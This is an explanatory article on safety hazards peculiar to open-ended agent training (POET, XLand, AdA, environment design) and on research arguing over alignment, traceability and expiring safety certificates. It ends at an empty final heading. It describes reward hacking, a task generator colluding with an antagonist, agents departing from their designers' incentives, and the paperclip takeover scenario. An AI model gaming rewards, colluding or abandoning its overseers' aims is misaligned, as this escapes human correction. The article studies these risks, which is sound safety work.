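# Safety problems peculiar to open-ended agent training

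## What open-ended agent training is

Open-ended training is a family of methods for building artificial agents in which the training process keeps producing new tasks or new agents, with no final task at which it stops. Machine learning more often uses directed training, in which designers fix one objective in advance, such as winning at Go or labelling photographs correctly, and an algorithm adjusts a program until it does well at that objective. The open-ended approach comes from the study of artificial life, whose researchers have long tried to reproduce on a computer something like biological evolution, which has kept producing new organisms, and new problems for them to solve, for billions of years. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argued for bringing the approach into mainstream machine learning. Nobody knows which sequence of practice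 tasks leads from present abilities to much more general ones, so it may be better to let the process find the sequence. But if no person writes the list of tasks, no person has decided in advance what the agents will learn to do, and researchers disagree about whether this creates hazards that directed training lacks.

### Agents, rewards and levels

In this field, an agent is a program that receives observations, picks an action, and then receives new observations that depend partly on that action. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the systems below, the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's numerical parameters. Reward is a number that the environment gives the agent at each step, and the return is the total reward over one episode, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and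 error for a policy with a high expected return. The designers' intended goal, the behavior that produces high reward, and the goal the trained agent in effect pursues can all differ.

A level is one instance of a task, such as a particular maze or obstacle course. The task generator creates or selects levels. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent at one moment in training.

The test-bed that Wang and colleagues used at Uber AI Labs illustrates these terms. A simulated two-legged robot has to cross an obstacle course. At each step it earns reward in proportion to the distance it moves forward, minus small penalties for tilting its body and for motor effort. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the episode ends. When the researchers trained walkers from scratch on difficult courses, the walkers learned to move forward to the first serious obstacle and then freeze, which kept the reward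 already earned and avoided the penalty for falling. The search had settled on a poor solution from which small changes only made things worse. The reward was hardly at fault, since crossing the course would have earned far more.

### POET: evolving the obstacle course along with the walker

POET is an attempt to avoid such dead ends. It keeps a list of pairs, each with one environment and one agent that trains in it. The list starts with a single pair, flat ground and a network with random parameters. A few numbers describe each environment (the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground). The algorithm then repeats a loop.

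1. *Copy and mutate.* An environment may have offspring once its agent scores 200 there, a little short of the 230 at which Wang and colleagues count a course as solved. POET makes up to 512 copies of the eligible environments and alters them at random, for instance by widening the gaps or lowering the stumps one notch. Each copy starts with a clone of its parent's agent.
2. *Filter.* POET runs the cloned agent in the new environment and discards the environment unless the score lies between 50 and 300. Anything lower suggests a course too hard to learn from, anything higher one too easy. The survivors queue in order of novelty, which POET measures as the average distance between an environment's numbers and those of the five most similar environments, past or present. Before admitting one, POET also tries out the agents from all the other environments on it and applies the filter again,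 because a course that troubles the parent's agent may be trivial for somebody else's. When the list is full (20 environments in the main runs), the oldest drop out.
3. *Train.* Each agent improves in its own environment. The training method, evolution strategies, makes 512 slightly perturbed versions of the network, scores each one, and shifts the parameters towards the perturbations that scored well. In symbols, the parameters θ become θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ E(θ + σεᵢ)εᵢ, where the εᵢ are the n random perturbations, σ is their size, E is the score and α is the length of the step.
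4. *Transfer.* At regular intervals POET tests every agent in every other environment, both as it stands and after one step of training there. If a visitor outscores the resident, a copy of the visitor takes the resident's place.

One episode from the experiments shows why the fourth step is there. The agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch, which worked well enough there. At iteration 400, its environment produced a child environment with small stumps. The child's agent inherited the crouch and kept stumbling, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred this agent back to the flat parent environment, where it replaced the crouching agent and eventually scored 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the crouching agent for 3,000 iterations without transfers, it never stood up or scored above 309. Practice on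 stumps led to better walking on flat ground, and a designer would probably not have thought to include stumps in a curriculum for flat ground.

Wang and colleagues then tried other methods on courses that POET had invented and solved. Evolution strategies alone, in five attempts on each of three courses, scored no higher than 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, against a pass mark of 230. A hand-built curriculum that moved step by step from flat ground towards the target, with the same amount of computation, often solved the easiest class of course but failed on the two harder classes. POET with transfers disabled solved none of the hardest class. The comparison favours POET in one respect, because the targets were courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues accept that some after-the-fact analysis is unavoidable for a method without a specific goal, and they do not claim that POET can solve a course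 chosen in advance.

POET varies the terrain but rewards every agent in every environment for moving forward efficiently. Wang and colleagues left varying the reward function between environments for future work. POET also caps gap width and stump height, so it must eventually run out of harder courses. The stated aim of its successor, *Enhanced POET* (2020), is a process that keeps producing and solving new challenges without bound, given enough computation.

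### XLand and AdA: generated games

In XLand, a simulated three-dimensional playground from DeepMind, the goals vary too. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a world (the layout, the objects and where everything starts), a game, and the policies of any other players. A game assigns each player a goal, which is a logical statement built from simple relations such as near, on, seeing and holding. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is "I see my opponent" and the hider's is "my opponent does not see me". A player earns 1 at every time step at which its goal is true and 0 otherwise, over an episode of 900 steps, or two minutes. The agent observes a first-person picture and a coded statement of its own goal, but not the other players' goals or the reward. Stooke and colleagues calculate that roughly 200 such relations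 can be combined into more than 10³⁷ different two-player games, not counting the different worlds in which each can be played.

Their training process has three layers. The bottom layer uses reinforcement learning to update a single agent's network on whatever tasks the agent currently receives. The middle layer trains a population of agents in parallel. A generator produces their tasks in response to how they perform, and its rules change to improve the population's scores on a separate validation set. The top layer runs the process in generations, with each new population starting by imitating the previous one and also playing against it. Stooke and colleagues found the changing supply of tasks particularly important, and plain reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks did not succeed.

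With so many incomparable games, there is no single score to maximize. Instead, they divide an agent's score on each game by the best score that any known mixture of agents can achieve, sort the results from worst to best, and take the 0th to 50th percentiles. One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at all 51 percentiles and strictly better at one or more. The standard rises as agents improve, because the best known scores rise. The resulting agent earned at least some reward on every humanly solvable task in a held-out test set.

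DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) extended this approach in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* with an agent named AdA. Their version of XLand adds production rules that turn objects into other objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The game may hide some or all of a rule, so the agent has to experiment. Each training episode consists of one to six trials at the same task. The world resets between trials but the agent's memory does not, so it can use what it learns in one trial in the next. After training, AdA's parameters stay fixed, but it keeps learning through its memory. The team reports that it adapts to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as trained human players do.

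Most tasks picked at random from a space of more than 10⁴⁰ are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything, so the Adaptive Agents Team screens them in two ways. In no-op filtering, AdA and a control policy that does nothing both attempt each candidate task, and the team keeps the task only if the two sets of scores meet certain conditions. This would expose a goal that is already true at the start, since doing nothing would earn as much as trying. The second method, prioritised level replay, keeps a fixed-size archive of the tasks on which AdA seems to have the most left to learn. With probability p, the system draws a task from the archive and trains on it. Otherwise, it draws a new task and scores its learning potential without training on it. If the new task scores higher than the lowest-scoring task in the archive, it replaces that task. A task can be replayed as long as its score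 stays high.

The fresh tasks come from a large pool that the team generated before training began. AdA's task generator therefore mostly selects existing tasks, whereas POET's creates each new environment during training by modifying an old one. The term "task generator" covers systems with quite different amounts of freedom.

### Random levels and chosen levels

The simplest task generator does not adapt to the agent. Domain randomization trains on levels from a fixed random distribution, so a rare kind of level stays rare however badly the agent does on it. The method became prominent as a way to transfer what robots learn in simulation to the physical world. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) randomized a simulator's rendering, including unrealistic textures, on the theory that with enough variety the real world would look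 like one more variation. A detector trained only on simulated images then located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. For agents that act, *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual recipe as building a simulator, calibrating it against the physical system, randomizing it, and searching for the policy with the best average return over all the variants.

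In unsupervised environment design, the generator responds to the agent. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed choosing levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the return the agent gets. Suppose the agent earns 9 on a level where 10 is possible, 2 on a level where 8 is possible, and 0 on a level that nobody can solve. The regrets are 1, 6 and 0, so the generator should choose the second level. A generator that sought low returns would choose the impossible level, and *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) gives this as the reason for preferring regret. The best achievable return is rarely known, so Dennis and colleagues train a second agent, the antagonist, and use its return as an estimate, which can be misleading. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes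 an attempt to use the method in simulated robotics, with a generator that could change a joint's resistance mid-episode. The generator and the antagonist ended up colluding, because the generator's reward goes up whenever the antagonist does well, fairly or not. Prioritised level replay, as *PACE* (2026) explains, drops the antagonist and scores levels from the agent's own attempts.

Later systems use a language model as the generator. OMNI-EPIC (2024), which Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) cite in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, writes environments as program code and chooses among them using a model's estimate of what people find interesting. Hughes and colleagues expect learned world models such as Genie (2024), neural networks that simulate how an environment responds to actions, to supply far larger and more realistic task spaces than hand-built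 simulators can.

### A definition that depends on an observer

Researchers used the word "open-ended" loosely for decades, generally to mean that a system keeps producing new and interesting things. Hughes and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, offered a definition precise enough to check. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be agents, levels, programs or anything else an observer can examine. The observer builds a statistical model from the first t artifacts and uses it to predict a later one, number T. The size of the prediction error is ℓ(t, T), and its expected value is E[ℓ(t, T)]. The system is open-ended for that observer if it satisfies two conditions.

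- *Novelty:* for every t and every T > t, there is some later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops studying, there is always a harder artifact to predict further on.
- *Learnability:* for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. The more of the history the observer has studied, the better the prediction of any given artifact.

In this invented example, an observer watches successive checkpoints of a walking agent and tries to predict how each will handle a set of obstacle courses. For comparison, the observer also watches two television sets, where the artifacts are the successive pictures. One set shows only random static, and someone keeps switching the other between arbitrary, unrelated channels. The numbers are prediction losses in arbitrary units.

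| System | Artifacts studied | Loss on no. 4 | Loss on no. 5 | Loss on no. 6 | Loss on no. 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking agent | 1 | 12 | 19 | 27 | 38 |
| Walking agent | 2 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 31 |
| Walking agent | 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 24 |
| Static | 1 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Static | 2 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Static | 3 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Switched channels | 1 | 40 | 55 | 47 | 61 |
| Switched channels | 2 | 40 | 55 | 47 | 61 |
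| Switched channels | 3 | 40 | 55 | 47 | 61 |

The rows show novelty and the columns show learnability. For the walking agent, the loss rises from left to right along each row, so an observer who stops studying falls further and further behind. Within each column, the loss shrinks with each extra checkpoint studied. The static is learnable, because the observer gets steadily better at estimating how random it is, but it isn't novel, because the loss is flat along each row. The seventh picture, for example, is no harder to predict than the fourth. The switched channels are novel but not learnable. They keep surprising the observer, and the dip at number 6 doesn't matter, since novelty only requires that something harder eventually turns up. But the loss stays the same within each column, because earlier channels carry no information about later ones. Hughes and colleagues use these two "noisy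 TV" cases to show why neither condition is enough alone.

The choice of loss function determines which surprises count, as the word "interesting" did in older, looser definitions. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who follows another laboratory's papers. The student ignores the choice of font and attends closely to a new method, so only surprises in the method count. They also require the observer to choose the loss without knowing the system, because otherwise anyone could find any system open-ended by choosing a loss that ignores what it produces.

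Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to both training systems above. AdA's checkpoints are novel to a human observer because the agent keeps acquiring abilities on unfamiliar tasks, and learnable because the selection of tasks makes those abilities appear in an order the observer can understand. POET's environments are novel because they mutate, and learnable because each mutation is small, so an environment's ancestors are useful for predicting it. A finite amount of data can't establish a claim about every future artifact, so Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended up to a time horizon. For AdA, they put that horizon at about a month of training, after which novelty levels off.

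The definition classifies systems by their output, so it does not exactly match the distinction between open-ended and directed training. AlphaGo had one fixed aim, to win at Go, but it counts as open-ended for expert human players because playing against itself kept producing strategies that could beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. A language model trained once on a fixed body of text does not count for any observer able to model that text. Whether a system counts also depends on the observer. Someone who already knew perfect play would find nothing novel in AlphaGo's games, while an average amateur would eventually stop learning from them, and AlphaGo would then no longer be open-ended for that amateur. Hughes and colleagues conclude that, for safety, the observers who matter are human, since a highly capable system might still find its own output learnable long after people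 could not.

A system can also meet the definition of open-ended without having explored its domain thoroughly. Go programs modelled on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, play at a superhuman level, but researchers looking for their weaknesses found strategies that beat them and that amateurs can learn.

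## The view that open-ended training has safety problems of its own

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman argue that whatever makes an open-ended search inventive also makes it hard to control, so open-ended training has hazards beyond those of directed training. People can oversee an open-ended system only if they have some idea of what it will produce and some way to change it, and the three researchers asked how far either is possible. Clune and Lehman had worked on POET, and all three believed theirs was the first paper to examine open-ended search in terms of AI safety. They use "open-ended search" to include searches for new learning algorithms and network architectures as well as agents, but their safety argument is mostly about agents.

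### Three layers that can come apart

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things that people tend to run together when they talk about what an AI system is "for".

The ideal objective is what the experimenter actually wants from the process. It might be a solution to a practical problem, a better understanding of open-endedness, or artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Safety is part of the ideal objective even if nobody writes it down, since someone who wants a useful robot presumably also wants it not to injure anyone.

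The explicit incentives are the reward or selection pressure that the algorithm applies. In directed training, these nearly always translate the ideal objective directly. For example, an engineer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended training, they are closer to a guess about which pressures will eventually, perhaps indirectly, produce something the experimenter wants. An experimenter hoping to get intelligence by imitating evolution would have organisms compete to survive and reproduce, without rewarding intelligence directly.

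The agent incentives are what a trained agent in effect pursues. Ecoffet and colleagues are discussing agents that can themselves learn, as AdA does through its memory. Their example is human hunger, which led our ancestors to eat enough to survive. But they point out that in rich countries, more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

Each gap between layers matches a type of failure that safety researchers had already recognized. Ecoffet and colleagues borrow a classification by Ortega and Maini (2018) and illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner. If the robot earns reward for collecting dirt, it might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. This is a specification problem, a gap between the ideal objective and what the explicit incentives encourage. If the robot never encountered a vase in training, it might break one, which is a robustness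 problem. Hunger in a world of plentiful food is also a robustness problem, because an incentive that worked well in one environment works badly in another. Assurance problems concern whether people can understand the agent and switch it off.

All of these can happen in directed training, so the case for a separate problem depends on how indirect the designer's influence is. When the vacuum cleaner punctures its bag, the engineer can look for the mistake in the reward, which was supposed to describe the desired behavior. A rule such as "survive and reproduce" never described the desired behavior, so if the search produces an unwanted agent, the designer may have no particular line to correct.

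Assurance could also become much harder. Researchers hope that open-ended systems will eventually design their own network architectures and learning algorithms, as evolution produced neurons and brains. Current methods for interpreting neural networks often need a lot of manual work and suit particular architectures. Neuroscientists have long tried to reverse-engineer the brain without success, and Ecoffet and colleagues suspect that even a moderately complex invented architecture could take an inordinate effort to understand. This worry is about future systems, since people chose the form of the networks in POET and XLand, and only the tasks and the networks' parameters changed during training.

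### The designer as regulator

Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to an economic regulator or an organization that funds research. A regulator sets rules and incentives and other people work out what to do under them, whereas a manufacturer decides what the product will be. Someone who subsidizes batteries can reasonably expect more batteries, but will have trouble predicting which inventions will follow or who will misuse them.

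Ecoffet and colleagues also imagine two societies, each trying to develop a particular technology. The first lets its scientists pursue any interest and share everything they find. In the second, a central agency tightly controls what scientists work on and what they share with each other. The second society would probably progress slowly. The first might well reach its goal, but it might also discover and publish better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons. The researchers do not claim to know the best arrangement between these extremes, and they think designers of open-ended systems face the same uncertainty.

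Designers may not be able to steer an open-ended search at all, in part because it is a complex system. Agents and environments change in response to each other, and a slight difference at the start can alter everything that follows. Ecoffet and colleagues say there may still be stable regularities at a higher level, which researchers could look for by restarting a search several times from the same point and comparing the results.

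They find evidence in biology for both optimism and pessimism about controlling open-ended processes. Breeders turned wolves into friendly, useful dogs, and another breeding program produced tame foxes within about 30 generations, so the products of an open-ended process can be very responsive to later shaping. Interventions in ecosystems have a worse record. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve.

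A fox breeder selects for the desired trait in every generation, while a person who releases toads changes one part of an ecosystem and then has little control over the rest. If the analogy to AI holds, it should be easier to correct an agent after an open-ended search has produced it than to steer the search while it is running. But two animal examples are weak evidence for this, and Ecoffet and colleagues mainly conclude from them that we should be humble about predicting the effects of an intervention.

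### Biological evolution as the worked case

Evolution is the only open-ended process known to have produced general intelligence, so Ecoffet and colleagues analyze it as if someone had started it with beneficial general intelligence as the ideal objective. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, and the agent incentives are human desires. These desires once reliably encouraged reproduction but no longer do so reliably. For example, people want sex but use birth control.

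On the usual view in AI safety, this looks like a failure, because the trained agents have stopped pursuing what the training process selected for and have become clever enough to get around it. But Ecoffet and colleagues think the divergence made the result worthwhile. Reason presumably spread because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. People then used it to ask where their desires came from and whether those desires were good, and they built cultures and institutions with other aims. A society that maximized reproduction would cut out love, justice, creativity and intellectual life as inefficient. In their view, "nearly everything of moral worth" comes from humans having escaped the incentives that produced them.

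Open-ended training fits poorly with what Ecoffet and colleagues call top-down AI safety, which tries to give an AI system the right objective and keep it faithful to that objective. This approach is largely motivated by the orthogonality thesis, defended by the philosopher Nick Bostrom among others. The thesis holds that an agent's capability and its aims are independent, so a very capable agent could have a trivial aim. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that takes over the planet's resources to make as many paperclips as possible, although it understands that the aim is pointless. If agents are like this, even a small mistake in the objective could be disastrous. But in open-ended training, the explicit incentives are only a crude stand-in for what the designer wants. An agent that stuck to them as faithfully as the paperclip machine sticks to paperclips would be a bad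 result, and Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that designers may want agents to transcend them.

The problem with this argument is that humans, who are a product of evolution, judge their departure from its incentives by their own values. A designer who wanted as many descendants as possible would regard birth control as a serious failure. People who train AI agents are in the designer's position, and agents that outgrew their incentives might be just as pleased with the result as humans are with theirs. The example has a good outcome only because Ecoffet and colleagues stipulate that evolution was aiming at beneficial intelligence.

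Their own three layers help to separate the issues. An agent that abandons its explicit incentives may move closer to the ideal objective or further from it. Love of justice and drug addiction, for example, both depart from maximizing reproduction. So the evolution case gives a reason not to treat following the explicit incentives as the whole of safety, at least when those incentives are crude, but it gives little reason to expect agents that abandon them to be good.

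Ecoffet and colleagues are aware of this gap, and ask whether agents from an open-ended search would share human values or respect the moral worth of humans, and how likely evolution was to produce something like human morality. They suggest the answer depends partly on moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively true. If it is correct, agents that reason well may be more likely to reach the same moral judgments as people. But philosophers disagree about moral realism, and Ecoffet and colleagues also think the orthogonality thesis has fairly strong support. They offer few confident recommendations, and in the near term they expect many of the risks to come from agents that learn in simulation and then fail in the physical world. Researchers who use directed training face this problem too.

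### Seven kinds of risk

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) made a broader and more definite case in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. They argued that open-ended AI has substantial risks of its own and that research on it should include safety from the start. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a revised version in 2026 as *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. This version calls for dealing with the safety problems before such agents are deployed on a large scale. It also claims that the problems differ in kind from those of systems with a bounded task or a fixed set of abilities.

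Sheth and colleagues adopt the definition of open-endedness from Hughes and colleagues, under which a system's artifacts must be novel and learnable for some observer. Engineers often treat a safety failure as a departure from intended behavior, which assumes that somebody can list the errors in advance. Nobody can do that for artifacts that have not yet been imagined, so Sheth and colleagues define safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks systematically, even when the artifacts are new. On this definition, running a high-stakes system without any risk management is itself a risk.

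They sort the hazards into seven groups:

1. *Unpredictability.* Suppose an open-ended system makes scientific discoveries, and one of them is a recipe for a dangerous virus. When the researchers start the system, they can't easily foresee that this recipe will appear.
2. *Creativity against control.* Detailed guidance restricts what the system can discover. The guidance can also become outdated as the agent acquires new skills and its environment changes.
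3. *Misalignment.* The system may pursue goals that its designers did not intend.
4. *Poor traceability.* It is hard to reproduce a run or find out what caused a particular result.
5. *Resource use.* The system may run for a long time, and need increasingly expensive evaluation, with no guarantee of a useful result.
6. *Trade-offs.* Sheth and colleagues think that speed, novelty and safety can't all be high at once.
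7. *Social effects.* Discoveries may come faster than society can absorb them, and the law may have no good answer about who is responsible for behavior that no developer designed.

Misalignment and traceability are the two groups of problems most directly related to how the training works. Sheth and colleagues argue that designers of an open-ended system usually arrange the search so that it will probably lead to things they value, rather than writing down a reward for the outcome they want. They may arrange it badly, or the agents may adopt goals other than those the arrangement favors, as humans did under evolution. The agents' goals may then keep changing, in which case an alignment test shows only whether they were aligned at the time. Even agents with no wish to do harm may end up in a situation where each has to harm the others to get by.

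Proponents of this view point out that open-ended training is hard to trace, because recreating an agent from the middle of a run requires the environments it met on the way and the feedback it received there. Explanations of the agent's behavior are also hard to test. With an ordinary model, a researcher can change one input and see whether the output changes. In an open-ended run, an early change may affect every later environment, which makes its effects hard to isolate.

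POET's upright walker on flat ground shows how hard it can be to trace where a behavior came from, because nobody could explain its gait without knowing about the course with stumps. Tracing it was still possible, since Wang and colleagues had recorded the training history and could check the explanation by training again without transfers. That was feasible in a simulator that needed little compute. It would be much harder with agents that act on the internet or with a run too expensive to repeat.

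### Why a safety certificate might expire

The argument is most exact about certification. Sheth and colleagues treat safety as a property of a system's whole future trajectory, meaning the sequence of artifacts it will go on to produce. A conventional safety assessment covers a system at one time. The assessor builds a model of the system from the artifacts seen so far, estimates the risk, and approves the system if the estimate is below some threshold. If the system keeps producing new kinds of artifact, the estimate can later rise above the threshold even though the assessor made no mistake.

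In a hypothetical case, an assessor approves an agent if its estimated chance of causing serious harm during a month's use is below 1%. At checkpoint 10 the estimate is 0.4%, so the agent passes. Training continues on newly generated levels, and the agent learns to use more tools. At checkpoint 40 the assessor repeats the estimate and gets 2.5%. The approval was correct at checkpoint 10, but anyone who still relies on it at checkpoint 40 is using an agent that would fail the same test.

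The trajectory as a whole also matters when the risk per checkpoint does not rise. Suppose each of 200 successive checkpoints is deployed for a month and has an independent 0.4% chance of causing serious harm. Even if every checkpoint passes its safety evaluation, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%.

This is a good argument against treating one approval as permanent. It does not show that the risk will rise, since the estimate at checkpoint 40 could just as well have been 0.1%, or that assessment fails, since the second assessment in the example found the problem. To conclude that oversight is inadequate, one also has to show that assessors can't repeat their work often enough or well enough. Sheth and colleagues base part of that case on novelty.

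### From novelty to danger

They argue that, with common ways of measuring prediction error, a high loss on an artifact means that the observer gave it a low probability. Novelty guarantees that there is always a later artifact with a higher loss, which the observer therefore considers less probable than the ones before it. They conclude that people will find it increasingly difficult to foresee whether future artifacts are safe.

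But the novelty condition concerns an observer who has stopped studying the system. An overseer would normally keep studying it, so the learnability condition is just as relevant.

In the previous section's invented example of the walking agent, an observer who keeps up and always predicts three checkpoints ahead has losses of 12, 15 and 16. These rise much more slowly than the losses of an observer who stops after the first checkpoint. The definition allows the losses of an observer who keeps up to rise, fall or stay level. Each of the three made-up loss formulas below satisfies both novelty and learnability. Here t is the number of artifacts studied and T is the index of the artifact to predict.

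| Loss ℓ(t, T) | Loss on the next artifact after studying 1 | After studying 10 | After studying 100 | Loss on artifact 1,000 for someone who stopped after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T² − t² | 3 | 21 | 201 | 999,999 |
| T − t | 1 | 1 | 1 | 999 |
| 1 − t/T | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.999 |

In the first row, even a diligent observer falls further behind. In the second, the observer always finds the next artifact equally hard to predict. In the third, the next artifact becomes almost completely predictable. All three systems are open-ended under the definition that Sheth and colleagues use, so the definition doesn't imply that oversight must fall behind.

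People may still fall behind for other reasons. Learnability requires that more study helps, but it doesn't limit how long the study takes, and a system might produce a thousand artifacts while its overseers examine one. Human memory is also limited. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading increasingly complex Wikipedia articles who eventually forgets what a derivative is, and then finds the article on the chain rule harder to understand than before. Learnability then fails, so the series is no longer open-ended for that reader. Likewise, they say, a system whose artifacts become too complex for people to understand may be unsafe, and is no longer open-ended from a human point of view. The definition therefore excludes the situation in which oversight breaks down most completely. That situation is still just as dangerous, but the reasons to expect it have to come from the limits of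 human attention and the speed of the system.

Another problem is that unpredictable artifacts are not necessarily harmful. A risk assessor needs to know the probability that an artifact will be unsafe, which can stay the same while the probability of any particular artifact falls. Suppose a system at first produces one of 1,000 equally likely designs, of which 10 are unsafe. Later it produces one of 1,000,000 equally likely designs, of which 10,000 are unsafe. The design that appears is now a thousand times less probable, but the risk is still 1%. If only 10 of the million designs were unsafe, the risk would have fallen to 0.001%. AlphaGo played moves that experts found very surprising, but they could at worst lose a game of Go. By contrast, the harm from the paperclip machine would be quite predictable.

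Sheth and colleagues could reasonably reply that these calculations assume somebody can tell which designs are unsafe. With a really new artifact, such as an unfamiliar molecule, the assessor may not know this. How serious the problem is therefore depends on what the system can produce and what its products can affect. POET produces obstacle courses with capped gaps and stumps, and walkers that exist only in a simulator, so novelty there is harmless. Novelty could be dangerous in a system that designs viruses or runs its own code on other people's computers. In the revised version of their paper, Sheth and colleagues accept that misalignment can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone.

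The argument from unpredictability can be taken too far, since safeguards would be futile if open-ended systems were unpredictable in every respect. Sheth and colleagues mention this as an objection others might raise. Their proposals for oversight and constraints make sense only if people can predict at least some of the properties that matter.

### Whether there is no objective

Sheth and colleagues have a second reason for thinking that open-ended systems are unpredictable. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they say, the reward function helps people predict what a trained agent will do, because the agent is more likely to do things that earn high reward. They believe open-ended AI has no such objective. A table in their paper contrasts the "fixed or explicitly specified objective" of other AI systems with goals that emerge from an open-ended process.

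This doesn't fit several of the main examples. AlphaGo counts as open-ended under the definition they adopt, and its goal throughout was to win at Go. POET, which they describe as an attempt at an open-ended system, rewards every walker for moving forward. In XLand, Stooke and colleagues attach a reward to every game, and someone who reads a player's goal can predict a good deal about what a well-trained agent will try to do. XLand does not have a single objective across all games.

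It would be more accurate to say that these systems have many explicit objectives, which the task generator keeps changing, and that none of them specifies what the designers want from the process as a whole. Ecoffet and colleagues made a similar point in 2020. Some searches come nearer to Sheth and colleagues' description, such as those that reward an agent only for behaving differently from its predecessors. Even these have an explicit incentive, though it gives very little indication of what the agent will do.

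Within a single XLand game, the reward matches the stated goal exactly, so any unintended tendencies would have to come from training across a huge number of games. Stooke and colleagues report such habits, which they describe as generally applicable rather than optimal for any specific task. For example, their agent will tag another player who is holding an object related to its own goal, whatever that player intends to do with it. Tagging removes the player from the world for three seconds. This is presumably useful in many competitive games, but in a cooperative one it might remove a partner who was about to help. Tagging is not part of any of the goals, and the observation doesn't show whether it is just a useful reflex or whether the agent has come to pursue something slightly different from the goals it receives.

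## The view that AI-generating algorithms should be built, with safety inside the design

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) urged researchers to put far more effort into building open-ended search, a year before he co-wrote the paper on its hazards. He proposed an AI-generating algorithm, a system that starts out simple and learns by itself whatever it needs to produce general AI. He thought this might be the fastest path to general AI but also more dangerous than the usual one, and he wanted the people who take it to do safety research as they go.

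### Learning the parts instead of assembling them

Clune calls the usual approach the manual path. Researchers first discover the components of intelligence one at a time, then combine the right versions into one working machine. He lists more than fifty candidate components, including particular kinds of network layer, memory and planning, and says the list is far from complete. He expects combining them to be very hard because they affect each other in complicated ways, and he thinks it might take a large team many years, as the Apollo program did.

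His alternative is to have algorithms learn the components. He divides the work into three pillars:

1. *Architectures.* A search algorithm finds the layout of the neural network.
2. *Learning algorithms.* The agent learns how to learn, so that it picks up each new task faster.
3. *Environments.* A generator produces the tasks, the rewards that define success in them, and the order in which the agent meets them. Clune considered this the hardest and least studied pillar, and he regarded POET as a first step.

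One reason Clune expected this to work was the history of machine learning. Programmers first tried to write computer vision systems by hand. Later they designed visual features by hand and let an algorithm learn how to use them, and from about 2012 they trained whole systems on data, which worked better. He expected the design of learning systems to change in the same way. His other reason was that evolution, a simple process, began with simple replicators and eventually produced the human mind.

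Evolution shows that such a process can produce general intelligence, but not how often or with how much computation. It used an enormous amount, as Clune acknowledged, and his approach relies on researchers finding shortcuts. We could only have found ourselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligent life, so its success here is poor evidence about the odds. Clune thought AI-generating algorithms were more likely than the manual approach to produce general AI first, but he was highly uncertain. He argued that even a 1% to 5% chance of their doing so would justify a corresponding share of research money.

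### A generator with no known reward

Rewarding the generator for environments that make agents more intelligent is difficult because there is no agreed measure of intelligence, and Clune sees two further obstacles. The measure may give no guidance for most of the search, just as IQ tests would not help someone breed intelligent bacteria. It may also point the search in the wrong direction. For example, rewarding engineers for devices that heated food a little faster would not have led to the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar.

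He therefore prefers an open-ended search that keeps generating varied challenges and solutions to them, expecting general AI to eventually appear among the solutions. Nobody has to define general AI beforehand, because "we will know it when we see it". This helps the search but creates a safety problem, because there is no specification to test the result against.

The generator still needs a reward, and Clune says he does not know what it should be. His most promising idea is to reward an environment if agents trained in earlier environments learn to do well in it faster than untrained agents, but still have something to learn there. For example, a new obstacle course would meet both conditions if an experienced agent needed 200 rounds of training to master it and an untrained one needed 1,000. It would fail the second condition if the experienced agent mastered it immediately.

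Both conditions concern only how quickly agents learn, so an environment that teaches them to deceive each other would qualify as easily as one that teaches them to climb stairs, as long as earlier practice helped.

Clune asks how to keep the generator relevant to people and to the real world. Otherwise, he says, it might produce an intelligence so alien that we could not communicate with it. He replies that a truly general intelligence could presumably learn to communicate with us if both sides made an effort, and that studying alien minds would be fascinating. He also suggests confining the environments to simulations of our own physics, or letting the generator draw tasks from the internet. But an agent could learn fluent English and still care about nothing that people care about, so being able to talk to it would not show that it was safe.

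### The dangers Clune acknowledged

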